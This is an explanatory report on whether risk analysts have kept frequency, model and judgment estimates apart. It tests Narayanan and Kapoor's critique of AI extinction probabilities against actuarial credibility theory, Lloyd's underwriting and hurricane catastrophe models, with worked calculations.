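# Whether risk practice ever kept frequency, model and judgment estimates apart

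## The three kinds of estimate in the 2024 critique, and what keeping them apart would mean

A risk estimate is a number for how likely some harm is over a given period, such as the chance that a driver crashes this year, a reactor core melts or an asteroid hits a city. Insurers use these estimates to price policies, engineers to choose which part of a plant to reinforce, and governments to rank dangers. An analyst can count how often the harm has happened before, calculate its chance from a theory of how the system works, or ask somebody who knows the field. In recent years researchers and forecasters have also published probabilities that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction, and those probabilities have entered policy debates.

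In July 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued that governments should not rely on estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI. Their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, appeared in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that there are "basically only three known ways" for a forecaster to convince a skeptic of a probability. They called these inductive, deductive and subjective, or in plainer terms, frequency, model and judgment estimates. They found that none of the three works for AI extinction.

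This verdict rests on claims about how insurers, engineers and scientists ordinarily analyze risk. Narayanan and Kapoor write that most risk estimates are inductive, and that probabilities usually come from "some grounded method". We can check those claims against the record. If the older fields never sorted their numbers by source, Narayanan and Kapoor are holding AI forecasters to a standard that nobody else has had to meet. That might still be a good standard, but it would need a separate defense.

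The complaint concerns public policy only. Nobody has to justify the odds they quote on the Kentucky Derby, but a government that restricts the open release of AI models has to give a reason, because a liberal state should not limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The two authors do not object to extinction forecasts as an academic exercise or as an aid to private companies. They took the same position in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they argued that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than restrictions based on demonstrated harm. They did not discuss the three kinds of estimate again in that piece.

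### Frequencies and reference classes

An insurer who wants to know how likely a driver is to crash looks at past crashes among similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases that the analyst counts as similar enough to the one at hand. It might be everyone who drives in the same city or, if the insurer knows more, everyone in that city of the same age with the same type of car. The estimate depends on which class the insurer chooses. If 5% of a city's drivers crash in a year but 9% of its drivers under 25 do, a new customer aged 22 could be assigned either probability, and the insurer can't tell from the crash records alone which to use.

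Narayanan and Kapoor concede that there is never a clearly correct reference class, and that in practice the analyst chooses one by intuition. This matters little for car insurance, because estimates might vary by 20% or so with the choice of past data, which is good enough for an insurer. For human extinction from AI, they see no usable class. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

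Yet they also describe the difference as "a matter of degree, not kind". Coin tosses lie at one end of their spectrum, car accidents come next, and geopolitical events lie further out. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on Greece's possible exit from the eurozone, which looked unique in 2015 but could be classed with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements, or forced currency conversions. AI extinction lies further out than all of these. Their objection is therefore that even the most similar past cases are too different, and deciding how much difference is too much itself requires judgment.

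In an earlier attempt, *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) looked for past cases to use as a starting point for estimating the risk from artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a human's. His classes gave estimates from 5% to 60% for AI control over the resources that humans now hold. The highest is twelve times the lowest, a much larger gap than the insurer's 20%. He called the work a rough, non-academic exercise that needed "a number of subjective judgment calls", so readers at least know that the figure is not a plain count.

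### Models and the six busts

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the model estimate with Arthur Conan Doyle's *The Adventure of the Six Napoleons*, in which Sherlock Holmes sets out on a stakeout and announces that the chance of catching his suspect is exactly two-thirds. He can be this precise because he has worked out that the suspect is searching six busts of Napoleon, one by one, for a jewel hidden in one of them. Neither the suspect nor the detectives know which bust holds it, and the rest of the suspect's behavior is, by assumption, predictable. Each bust therefore has a one-in-six chance of holding the jewel, and Holmes can calculate probabilities about the hunt by counting busts, without any record of past burglaries.

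He needs a complete list of the places where the jewel could be and a reason to treat the busts as equally likely, and the calculation cannot supply either. The only reason here is that nobody has evidence favoring one bust over another.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI forecasters have no such model, because the unknowns concern technological progress and governance rather than a physical system. They cite attempts to predict how much computing power a human-level AI would need. Several of these are based on the assumption that it needs about as many computations as a human brain, and on a second assumption about how many the brain performs. Even if both were correct, the result would give no information about loss of control. *Dark Speculation* (2025) contains a more radical version of the objection, that for the most advanced AI, analysts cannot even list all the events they would want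 to assign probabilities to.

The only extinction risk for which the authors accept a probability estimate is asteroid impact, and that estimate mixes two kinds of evidence. It comes from "a combination of inductive and deductive" reasoning, using both observed impacts and physics. The authors think that this works only because the system is purely physical.

### Judgment and track records

Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a forecaster with neither a reference class nor a theory can only guess. Their example is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, which they consider the most elaborate and best-run exercise of its type. The XPT used expert elicitation, a set procedure for getting probabilities from specialists and combining them. A simple version would be to ask ten engineers separately for the chance that a bridge cable snaps this year and report the middle answer. Rose Hadshar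 and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament in 2022, describe four months of work in four stages by 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events. The organizers rewarded participants for persuasive reasons as well as for accuracy.

The answers stayed far apart. Among the AI experts, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, with a quarter of them at 12% or above and a quarter at 0.25% or below. Among the superforecasters, the median was 0.38% and the 75th percentile was 1%. The estimates of an AI expert near the top of the range and a superforecaster near the bottom differed by a factor of at least 100. Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on the forecasters' written reasons, which contained hardly any quantitative models and seemed to them much like anyone else's speculation about superintelligent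 machines.

They trust surveys even less than tournaments, and think policymakers should ignore a bare average of researchers' answers. The people who run such surveys can also be modest about them. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), the survey team describes AI researchers as well placed to make "educated guesses".

Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons why past successes may not justify a number that a forecaster cannot explain. The first is that skill may not carry over from one kind of question to another. Nobody would believe an excellent election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The second is that greatly overstating tiny risks may barely affect a forecaster's track record. In their example, forecasters F and G both know the true probability of everything. F always reports it, while G does the same but never goes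 below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, G is wrong on only 1% of questions, and by less than one percentage point.

Suppose G's floor is ε, here 0.01. The logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what then happened, and under it F's average advantage per question is of the order of ε². Under the Brier score, which is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, the advantage is of the order of ε³. Luck shifts an average over N questions by roughly √(0.1/N). Detecting F's advantage therefore takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ questions with the logarithmic score, which is a hundred million, and 1/ε⁶ with the Brier score, which is a trillion. These totals assume that F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would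 cancel and something like a hundred thousand questions would be enough, but that still wouldn't help with forecasts of extinction.

The authors make two further points about judgment that apply well beyond AI. The first is that a judgment estimate "does not get around the need" for one of the other two bases. People often cannot explain their reasoning, whether it rests on past cases, theory or both, and a judgment estimate only spares them from having to. On this account, judgment is hardly a third source of knowledge, because a judgment estimate that rests on neither past cases nor theory has no basis. The second point is that a careful forecast is always partly a guess, because it has to allow for the chance that its model is wrong, and no model can calculate that chance for itself. An engineer who adds a margin to a calculated accident rate is in the same position, although a field with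 a long run of tested calculations can at least count how often they were wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor also do not object in principle to probabilities for unique events. They describe their argument as empirical and accept that better grounds could appear one day. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, a reply by Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus, defends a role for such estimates in policy, as does a reply in Lawfare.

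### Priors and Bayes' rule

The critique's authors suspect that extinction forecasts mostly reflect the "priors" with which people enter the forecasting community. A prior is the probability, or the whole spread of probabilities, that somebody holds before counting new data. An insurer's belief that 10% of new customers are dangerous drivers, before any of them has driven a mile on its policies, is a prior. Bayes' rule is the formula for revising it:

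P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is the hypothesis, E is the new evidence, and the bar means "given". Suppose that dangerous drivers have a 30% chance of a crash in a year and the rest have 5%. A customer crashes. Dangerous drivers who crash make up 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03 of all customers, and other drivers who crash make up 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045. The chance that this customer is a dangerous driver is therefore 0.03 / 0.075, or 40%, up from 10%.

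The formula works the same way whether the insurer calculated the 10% from old claims or an experienced underwriter supplied it from memory. A reader who sees only the 40% cannot tell which. The prior hardly matters when there is plenty of evidence, since many crashes would push almost any starting figure toward the same answer, but it determines most of the result when there is little. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this second case applies to AI. They cite the XPT's own report, which found that few participants changed their minds.

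### What "kept apart" could mean

Bayes' rule makes it easy to combine a count with an opinion, and the asteroid estimate combines a count with a theory. Keeping sources apart could therefore mean three things for risk analysts: separate inputs, separate labels or separate standing. With separate inputs, each published number rests on only one kind of source. With separate labels, a number mixes sources, but the analysts record which part came from which. With separate standing, people accept, discount or refuse a number because of the kind of source behind it.

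An invented case shows how the three kinds of estimate differ. A port authority wants to know the yearly chance that a chemical tank will leak into the harbor. Records from similar tanks show 8 leaks in 4,000 tank-years, or 0.002 per tank per year. An engineer calculates that the retaining wall around the tank would fail to hold one leak in ten. Neither figure allows for salt air, so a panel of corrosion specialists advises the authority to multiply the result by 1.5. The authority publishes the product, 0.002 × 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.0003, or 3 chances in 10,000 a year.

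That number fails the test of separate inputs. It passes the test of labels only if the authority prints the three factors and their origins with it. The test of standing depends on how the regulator uses the number. If she reads the whole breakdown and still adopts 0.0003, the sources count alike, however well they are labelled. If she removes the panel's factor because it is only opinion, and regulates on 0.0002, the kinds of source have separate standing. Removing it because the same panel had misjudged five earlier tanks would not show this, since her objection would be to these specialists and not to judgment in general. Nor would distrusting the leak rate because it rests on only 8 leaks. In both cases she would be taking ordinary care to weigh evidence by its quality, which a field can do for centuries without ranking the three kinds.

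Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain clearly the process and evidence behind their forecasts, and they praise the XPT for doing so. They do not ask that each estimate use only one kind of input, since they accept the asteroid figure. But their conclusion does require governments to treat the kinds of estimate differently. They want governments to disregard extinction estimates because only judgment supports them, even when the forecasters openly admit this.

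The two authors contrast AI forecasting with insurance, their 2024 example of a sound frequency estimate. In its summary of their later paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, the Austin ML Journal Club (2025) reports the same contrast, between AI risk probabilities without a meaningful foundation and insurance prices based on actuarial data. This report therefore examines insurance rates first, then hurricane losses, reactor accidents, asteroids, climate change, the Space Shuttle and the assessment of offenders. It applies the same three tests, of inputs, labels and standing, to each.

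## How an insurance rate is made from claims records and judgment

An insurer that prices policies from past claims often has too few of them. A city may have thousands of crashes a year, but a single delivery firm there may have had only three, which is weak evidence about whether its drivers are careless or unlucky. Delivery firms as a class have a longer record, but this firm may not be typical of them. Actuaries, who calculate insurance prices, have to combine the two records. They do this with credibility theory, which requires at least one number that may not be available from the claims.

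### A clothing factory in Illinois

In 1918 American insurers were still working out how to price workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees for injuries at work. In *The Practice of Experience Rating*, G. F. Michelbacher worked through the whole calculation for a real clothing manufacturer in Illinois. He first sorted its payroll into three classes: clothing makers, office clerks, and outside salesmen, collectors and messengers. The insurers' manual listed a rate for each class, from 33 cents per $100 of wages for the clothing makers down to 11 cents for the clerks. Applying those rates to the wages the firm had paid over three and three-quarter years gave a total of $5,079.

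The factory's own record was much better than that. Nobody had died or suffered a permanent total disability, and the other injuries had cost $475. Because that amount reflected earlier conditions and rules, Michelbacher multiplied each year's losses by a factor to bring them up to date. In his sample table, the factor for 1914 adds 9% for changes in how officials administered the law and how claimants behaved, 10% for industrial conditions, 4% for amendments to the law, and 64% for the insurer's expenses, taxes and profit. An insurer can look up its expenses, but it has no such record of claimants' attitudes. The adjustment raised the factory's $475 to $987.

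The charge would therefore have been $987 based on the factory's own record and $5,079 based on its class. The plan charged $3,878, which is 23.6% below the class rate.

Several decisions had already shaped both records. The committee of actuaries behind the plan ignored claims more than four years old because they believed conditions changed too fast for older ones to help. If an accident involved five or more people, they counted only the first $12,500 of its cost. They rated deaths and permanent total disabilities separately from lesser injuries. After some debate, they grouped the loss of a hand, leg or eye with the lesser injuries, while Pennsylvania grouped it with deaths. Both groupings were reasonable, and the actuaries had no statistics that could have decided between them.

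They also needed to know, for each industry, how the cost of permanent total disabilities compared with the cost of deaths. Nobody had that figure, so they assumed it was 23.3% in every industry. They could check the factors based on this and other assumptions against New York claims from policies of 1914. The factors overstated the combined cost of deaths and permanent total disabilities by only $8,970 in about $1.77 million, or half of one percent. Some of the errors had canceled out. In the second-cheapest group of classes, for instance, the factors put these injuries at 14.9% of all losses, when the true share was 19.4%.

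Even the class rates contained judgment. Albert Whitney wrote in *The Theory of Experience Rating*, the companion to Michelbacher's paper, that most classes had too little claims experience behind their rates and that in many cases insurers had supplemented it with judgment. The factory's price therefore mixed claims records with judgment even before anyone compared the factory with its class.

### How much weight a customer's own record gets

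Whitney's problem was to find a fair balance between the class and the customer. A machine shop with no history should pay the machine-shop rate, while a very large one can safely pay for its own accidents. For everyone in between, the plan used this rule:

x = P + z(p − P)

Here P is the rate for the class, p is the rate based on the customer's own losses, and x is the rate the customer pays. The credibility weight z ranges from 0, where the customer's record makes no difference, to 1, where only that record counts.

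Whitney derived z with a form of Bayes' rule. The class supplies the prior: the true accident rates of its firms spread around the class average in a bell curve, with standard deviation σ. The firm's own record is the new evidence. If the firm has n workers, luck alone gives its observed accident rate a variance of about P(1 − P)/n. The most probable true rate is then an average of the two rates, in which the more precise one gets more weight. If the class average is itself well established, the weight on the firm's record is

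z = Pn / (Pn + K), where K = P²(1 − P)/σ²

Pn is the number of accidents expected for the firm based on the class average. In practice insurers measured it in dollars of premium, so actuaries often write the formula as Z = P/(P + K), where P now means the whole expected premium. K is then the premium at which a customer's own record gets a weight of one half.

To calculate K, an actuary needs to know σ, which measures how much the firms in one class really differ in danger. This is a question of fact that enough records could have answered, but Whitney thought that doing so for every class was "utterly out of the question". He concluded, "In practice K must be determined by judgment."

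According to Michelbacher, the committee's actuaries tried several assumptions about how σ rises with the accident rate, kept the ones whose results best matched the judgment of actuaries and underwriters (the people who decide which risks to accept and on what terms), and tested them on 190 Illinois customers. They then looked for a simpler formula that gave roughly the same answers, and a fixed K did so reasonably well, at 18,000 for deaths and permanent total disabilities and 8,000 for everything else. For other states they only scaled the Illinois figures to local benefits and rates, which gave New York 28,800 and 8,600. Anyone who saw only the New York figures could easily have thought they came from calculation alone.

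The Illinois values gave the clothing factory's record a weight of 4% for the most serious injuries and 35% for the rest. The second weight strongly affected the price. If the committee had set K for that weight at 4,000 instead of 8,000, the factory would have paid about $3,320. With a K of 16,000, it would have paid about $4,340, which is 31% more with the same claims and class rates. Nobody proposed 4,000 or 16,000, so the comparison shows only how sensitive the price was to K. Still, the gap is wider than the 20% or so that Narayanan and Kapoor thought an insurer's choice of past data might make.

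Later actuaries found ways to estimate the missing quantity from claims. The best-known method carries the name of the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann, who published it in 1967:

Z = n / (n + k), where k = (variance within risks) / (variance between risks)

The variance within risks measures how much one customer's results vary from year to year through luck. The variance between risks measures how much customers differ in their long-run averages. Suppose a typical delivery firm's yearly claims have a variance of 4, and the firms' long-run averages have a variance of 1. Then k is 4, and a firm with four years of records gets a weight of 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5. If the firms were more alike, with a variance between them of only 0.25, k would be 16 and the same four years would get a weight of 0.2, because a bad run is more likely to be luck when the firms in a class are similar.

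Whitney's K is the same ratio in different units. P(1 − P) is the variance within risks for one worker, σ² is the variance between risks, and the extra P converts workers into expected accidents. The later method therefore kept the old structure but replaced a judgment with an estimate wherever an insurer has records from enough similar customers. A current open textbook chapter, *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, estimates both variances from the data, but the actuary still decides which customers count as similar.

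Insurers also applied experience rating to ordinary motorists. Bühlmann (1966), in *Experience Rating and Credibility*, used the example of the Swiss car tariff of 1963, which had 22 grades. Drivers paid from 60% to 280% of the basic premium.

### Where the 1,082 claims come from

An older rule starts with the number of claims a group needs before an insurer can rely on that group's record alone, and does not consider how much customers differ. L. H. Longley-Cook explained the reasoning for students in *An Introduction to Credibility Theory* in 1962.

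If accidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the actual number of claims in a group with n expected claims will typically differ from n by about √n, which is 1/√n of the expected total. On a bell curve, 90% of results fall within 1.645√n of n. An actuary who wants a 90% chance of being within 5% of the expected number therefore needs 1.645/√n to equal 0.05, so n = (1.645/0.05)², or about 1,082. A group with at least that many claims has "full credibility", which means a weight of 1.

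Smaller groups get a weight of √(n/1,082). The formula uses a square root because the random error in a group's record shrinks with the square root of its size. Multiplying a small group's record by this weight reduces the effect of luck on its price to the level the actuary already accepted for a full-sized group.

If a group has 270 claims and its losses are 1.3 times the average, its own record gets a weight of √(270/1,082), or about 0.50, so it pays 0.50 × 1.3 + 0.50 × 1.0 = 1.15 times the average rate. If the actuary wants to be 95% sure instead of 90%, the multiplier rises from 1.645 to 1.96 and the standard from 1,082 claims to 1,537. The weight then falls to about 0.42, and the group pays about 1.13 times the average rate for the same claims record.

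That is a small difference, but the actuary could have chosen other settings. Longley-Cook's table runs from 271 claims, for a 90% chance of being within 10%, to 10,623, for a 99% chance of being within 2.5%. The same group would pay 1.30 times the average at the first standard and about 1.05 times at the second. He called the choice of settings "arbitrary", but argued that a common standard makes an insurer treat its groups consistently, and that a very high one would leave premiums lagging behind changes in accidents.

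Mayerson, Jones and Bowers reported that American car insurers generally used a standard of 1,084 claims for automobile liability. They noted that this figure comes from the number of claims, but insurers applied it to the pure premium, which is the average cost of claims per insured unit and so also depends on how large the claims are. In a teaching example from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2011), accounting for claim size raises the requirement from 1,082 claims to about 3,517 if the standard deviation of claim sizes is 1.5 times their average.

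In the same example, the actuary also chooses whether to state the standard as a number of exposures (units of insured risk) or a number of claims. One territory had 3,000 exposures and 330 claims in a year. Its record gets a weight of 41.3% if the standard is in exposures and 30.6% if it is in claims. The weights differ because the conversion between exposures and claims uses the statewide rate of 0.2 claims per exposure, and this territory's rate was only 0.11.

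### What actuarial standards leave to judgment

American actuaries still have much of this discretion under their written professional standards. Under standard number 25, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Credibility Procedures* (2013), they should use professional judgment whenever they select, develop or apply a credibility procedure, because the work is "not always a precise mathematical process". An actuary may give a set of data full, partial or zero weight without a rigorous mathematical model. If there is no relevant outside experience, she uses professional judgment to set the estimate, taking account of any records the customer has. The Actuarial Standards Board's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists work on many other standards, including the one on risk classification, but no revision of this one.

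The standard also limits that discretion. Outside data must resemble the customer's in features such as coverage and the frequency and severity of claims, and the actuary should not use data that she cannot adjust to fit. In its background notes, the Actuarial Standards Board describes newer statistical models that allow a further check. The actuary fits the model to part of the data and tests how well it predicts the rest, so her judgment about weights is at least open to correction.

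Actuaries valued judgment before credibility theory existed. The historian Theodore Porter has described how British actuaries defended it to Parliament in 1853.

The standard requires little labelling of judgment. Actuaries should disclose the credibility procedure they used "whenever appropriate in the actuary's professional judgment", so they decide whether to reveal it. Often the actuary could not give a full breakdown anyway. Longley-Cook explained that somebody revising a rate rarely knows the precise basis of the existing one. It may come from a certain number of claims, an adjustment for earlier experience, or "informed judgment", and part of it may be out of date. He gave this as a reason an actuary cannot simply add the old claims to the new ones and divide by the total exposure.

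Opinion can stay in a rate for a long time. If underwriters guess the first rate for a new type of policy, and each later revision gives the new claims a weight of 0.2, the original guess still makes up 0.8⁵, or about a third, of the rate after five revisions. By then the insurer would probably describe the rate as drawn from claims experience, which would be mostly right because claims make up the other two-thirds.

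Actuaries have also not given opinion less weight merely because it was opinion. Whitney accepted that a class rate based on few claims should get less weight relative to a customer's own record, but he doubted that it was expedient to recognize this in the rating plan, except by being readier to change such rates later. The simplified formula therefore used one K for every class in a state. It gave a class rate that underwriters had partly guessed the same weight as an equal rate based on ample claims.

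Arthur Bailey, whom Longley-Cook considered the leading authority on credibility, defended the use of prior knowledge on principle. In 1950 he complained that statistics textbooks treated anything known before the data arrived as worthless. Actuaries, he wrote, had staged "an organized revolt against discarding all prior knowledge". He explained that they could use such knowledge because an insurance bureau revises thousands of rates at frequent intervals, so it can tolerate errors in single rates as long as they balance out over the group. Someone forecasting a single event lacks this advantage. If an underwriter's guess about bakeries is wrong, the bureau will gradually correct it using the bakeries' claims.

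### Risks with no usable class

When an insurer has no class to start from, an underwriter sets the price case by case, from experience and whatever facts are available. Insurers call this judgment rating. Longley-Cook quotes Bailey's description of how it works for a new type of policy. Individual underwriters may disagree widely about the price, but "the consensus of opinion invariably produces a rate", and they soon come to think of it as the right one. When claims arrive, the underwriters ask only how far to move the existing rate.

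Some risks produce too few claims to base a rate on. Lloyd's of London, a market where underwriters take on unusual risks, has long been the standard example, and economists and philosophers have argued over what its prices mean. Feduzi, Runde and Zappia, in *De Finetti on the Insurance of Risks and Uncertainties*, trace the dispute to 1921, when the economist Frank Knight considered policies that would pay a business if a royal coronation did not take place as planned. He thought the underwriters might be grouping cases loosely by intuition, but that in such extreme examples the price was close to "pure guesswork".

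In the same year, John Maynard Keynes denied that a quoted price reveals a definite probability. Suppose an underwriter accepts £5,000 to cover a loss of £100,000. Leaving costs aside, he must think the chance of loss is below 5% if he wants to profit, but he need not have decided whether it is 4% or 0.4%. Keynes pointed out that brokers quoted different prices on the same evidence, and that a rush of customers could raise a price without changing the probability, because the underwriter was balancing his book of bets. In his account, underwriters distinguished such "occasional" gambles from the regular business of insurance.

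The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti took the opposite view. He held that a probability is a person's degree of belief, measurable by the bets the person would accept. He concluded that any risk is insurable if somebody is willing to take it, and cited Lloyd's as proof. He also thought an insurer always judges an isolated event, even when it sells a thousand similar policies. De Finetti's argument explains how an underwriter can act on a number that isn't based on any frequency, but it doesn't answer Keynes's point that the price only loosely determines that number.

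Two practitioners' accounts seem closer to Keynes's view. Feduzi and colleagues cite Taylor and Shipley, who both spent many years in the Lloyd's market. They say they would step back from a model and decide how accurate it could be. When uncertainty was high, they relied on qualitative methods and used probability figures only as an illustration. Other practitioners may have worked differently.

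*De Finetti on Uncertainty* describes surveys in which actuaries were asked to price particular scenarios. They started from the expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the cost, and raised the price when the probability was ambiguous. The increases followed no obvious rule. For an expected loss of $1,000, one actuary might ask for $1,200 and another for $2,000. Such a surcharge does not by itself separate judgment from frequency, because a probability calculated from only a few claims can also be ambiguous.

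The reinsurer Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, came nearer to ranking the sources. Feduzi and colleagues reproduce its 2005 conditions for a risk to be insurable. The insurer must be able to measure the probability of loss, the losses must be largely independent of one another, and there must be enough of them for the average to stabilise. Car accidents meet these conditions, unlike nuclear accidents. Since insurers normally measure the probability by counting similar events, a strict reading would rule out any risk for which they have only an underwriter's opinion.

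Insurers are reluctant to cover new dangers such as pandemics and environmental catastrophes, and they often say this is because the probabilities are unknown. Economists have suggested other explanations, including that customers know more about their own risk than the insurer does. The conditions also involve more than probability. A nuclear accident would be hard to insure even if everybody agreed on how likely it was, because a single one could ruin the insurer. Insurers in the market for unusual risks still quote prices for cases that don't meet all the conditions.

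Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of these private bargains, since their complaint is about governments. Workers' compensation is a harder case for them because the benefits in the Illinois factory's policy came from a state law, and their price depended on a constant that a committee had chosen largely by judgment.

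## How hurricane loss models took over from the storm record

An insurer may charge too little for houses on the Florida coast for decades without noticing, until a storm bankrupts it. It would notice a wrong price for bakeries sooner. Insurers now estimate hurricane losses with catastrophe models, computer programs that simulate thousands of storms and calculate the damage each would do to today's buildings. These programs combine counts, calculations and opinions.

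### What insurers relied on before Hurricane Andrew

Hurricane Andrew struck South Florida on August 24, 1992, as a Category 5, the highest category on the wind-speed scale for hurricanes. It was the first major hurricane (Category 3 or above) to make landfall in the state in 17 years, according to Verisk's *Twenty-Five Years After Hurricane Andrew, AIR Analyzes the Impact*, and cost insurers an estimated $15.5 billion. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026) reports that official sources cite at least 11 insurer insolvencies, while the industry body Triple-I counts at least 16 failures in 1992 and 1993.

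Accounts differ on how these companies had estimated what a storm could cost them. The modeling firm AIR Worldwide says many relied on their limited claims histories. Insurance Journal's *The Evolution of Catastrophe Modeling Since Hurricane Andrew* (2022) describes rules of thumb based on premiums, and Business Insurance (2012) mentions an arbitrary percentage of the insured value in an area. Methods probably varied by company. Many of these accounts come from firms that sell models and have a reason to make the older methods look crude, but the failures after Andrew support what they say.

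Luck alone could make a claims history misleading. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) lists 13 major hurricanes reaching southeast Florida in 125 years in its table of past landfalls, or about one a decade. If storms arrive independently and at a steady rate, an insurer with 20 years of claims from that region has a one-in-eight chance of having seen no major hurricane and a nearly three-in-four chance of having seen no Category 5.

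More customers would not have helped insurers estimate how often hurricanes occur. The credibility rule that requires 1,082 claims assumes that accidents happen independently, but one hurricane can produce tens of thousands of claims in a day, and all of them count as a single event for that estimate.

*Are Insurers Prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (PropertyCasualty360, 2016) explains that no major hurricane had struck near a large population for decades, while coastal property values grew rapidly and insurers did not monitor how much they had at stake. From the 1930s, insurers had used pins on maps to mark the properties they covered against wind, so that they would not insure too many on one dangerous stretch of coast. Most had stopped by the 1960s and 1970s because the work was slow and catastrophes were few. Hurricane Hugo cost insurers only $4 billion in 1989, which made them more complacent.

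Three months after Hurricane Andrew, Karen Clark, a pioneer of hurricane modeling, wrote in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* (Clark, 1992) that the storm was not the "Big One" and should not have surprised insurers. She was criticizing companies that her own firm hoped to have as customers, but actuaries came to agree with her. The American Academy of Actuaries (2001) described a general trend away from long claims histories and toward models in setting catastrophe rates.

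### From a simulated storm to an insured loss

A catastrophe model estimates how often storms come separately from what they would destroy, whereas a claims history combines the two. Modelers can estimate frequency from more than a century of storms, including those that hit empty beaches, and damage from the buildings that stand today.

Modelers first fit probability distributions to features of past Atlantic hurricanes in the government's database, such as central pressure, size, forward speed and place of landfall. A computer program then draws thousands of artificial storms from those distributions. The frequencies come mostly from counts of past storms, but the counts are small. Florida had 75 hurricane landfalls in the 125 years of the record, of which 32 were major and only three were Category 5. The typical random error in a count of three is √3, or more than half the count, so estimates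 for the worst storms depend heavily on which curve the modeler chooses to fit. Modelers also have to map the winds expected once in 250 years, a period twice as long as the record.

Even the count of past hurricanes involves some interpretation. Modelers may change an old storm's recorded strength if they can justify it, and Florida's Commission describes the resulting list as the modeler's "most appropriate interpretation of the historical hurricane record".

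The program next calculates the wind at each address. A formula gives the wind speed at every distance and direction from the storm's center, and the program estimates friction from land-cover maps, since wind slows more over a forest than over open water. Some models first calculate the wind higher up, then multiply it by a conversion factor to get the wind near the ground. This step is mainly calculation, and modelers check the results against measured winds from storms such as Charley in 2004 and Michael in 2018. The conversion factor is uncertain, so someone has to decide how to allow for that.

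For a given type of building, a damage curve gives the share of its value that a wind of, say, 90 or 130 miles an hour would destroy. The Florida standards require modelers to derive these curves from a combination of insurance claims and engineering analysis, supported by laboratory tests, field tests or inspections after storms.

The damage curves in a hurricane model depend partly on judgment. Claims do not measure damage directly, because they also depend on when an insurer treats a house as a total loss and how readily its customers go to court. Modelers often don't know a building's roof type or age, so they have to assume it. They must also estimate how much less damage a one-story wooden house from 1995 would suffer at five wind speeds, up to 160 miles an hour, if it had one improvement such as window shutters or heavier roof nails. Few claims files are likely to isolate the effect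 of the nails at 160 miles an hour, so engineers must calculate it or make an informed estimate. The Commission's reviewers read summaries of expert opinion along with the test reports and technical literature behind the curves.

Finally, the program applies the terms of the insurance policy. Subtracting a deductible is arithmetic, but modelers must also allow for "demand surge", the rise in the price of building labor and materials after a disaster. They have to estimate it from a limited number of past disasters.

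A hypothetical house shows how the steps combine. It is insured for $200,000 with a $4,000 deductible, and the program simulates 10,000 years. In 100 of those years, winds at the house reach about 130 miles an hour and destroy 40% of its value. In another 400, they reach about 110 and destroy 10%. The insurer pays $76,000 in each of the worse years and $16,000 in each of the others, an average of $1,400 a year over the whole simulation. If the engineers had estimated 60% damage at 130 miles an hour instead of 40%, the average would be $1,800, or 29% more, with the same storms.

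### Four scientists and a five-year outlook

In March 2006 Risk Management Solutions (RMS), one of the three major modeling firms, changed the first of these steps. It replaced the average frequency of hurricanes since 1900 in its model with a forecast for the next five years. Boissonnade, Muir-Wood and Lonfat gave the firm's reasons in *Atlantic Basin, US and Caribbean Landfall Activity Rates over the 2006-2010 Period*. Atlantic hurricane activity had been high since 1995, and scientists disagreed about the cause. The United States had seen about 180 hurricane landfalls since 1900, too few to measure a multiyear change in the strongest storms or in where they struck.

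RMS therefore used expert elicitation. In mid-October 2005 it brought together four hurricane scientists, Jim Elsner, Kerry Emanuel, Tom Knutson and Mark Saunders, with a neutral facilitator. It asked them how many hurricanes, and how many major ones, to expect over the next five years in the Atlantic as a whole and at the US coast, and how long the active period would last. PropertyCasualty360's *Fla., Gulf Hurricane Losses to Jump 40%, RMS Says* (2006) reports that they agreed landfalls were now more likely than the long-run average, but not on whether natural cycles or global warming was the main cause. According to the RMS paper, they considered increases of about 20% in landfalls of Category 1 and 2 storms and 35% in those of major storms likely.

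In *82 Billion Prediction*, a post on his blog, Pielke (2010) gave a critical account of how RMS reached a single number. The four scientists produced four estimates, all above the historical average but otherwise dissimilar, and RMS averaged them. The expected number of major landfalls rose from 0.63 to 0.90 a year, an increase of 43%. The firm's own paper gave an increase of 35%, and Institutional Investor's *RMS Estimates 40% Increase in Modelled Hurricane Losses* gave 30%.

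Insurance Journal's *Risk Management Solutions Predicts Hurricane Activity to Increase Losses by 40 Percent* (2006) gives the 40% increase for Florida and the Gulf Coast, and adds that RMS was also revising its damage curves using claims from 2004 and 2005. The 40% seems to come from storm frequency alone, since RMS later described it as a comparison with losses calculated from long-run frequencies. The increase for the Mid-Atlantic and Northeast was 25% to 30%. A 40% rise in the frequency of both kinds of storm would raise the invented house's average loss from $1,400 a year to $1,960.

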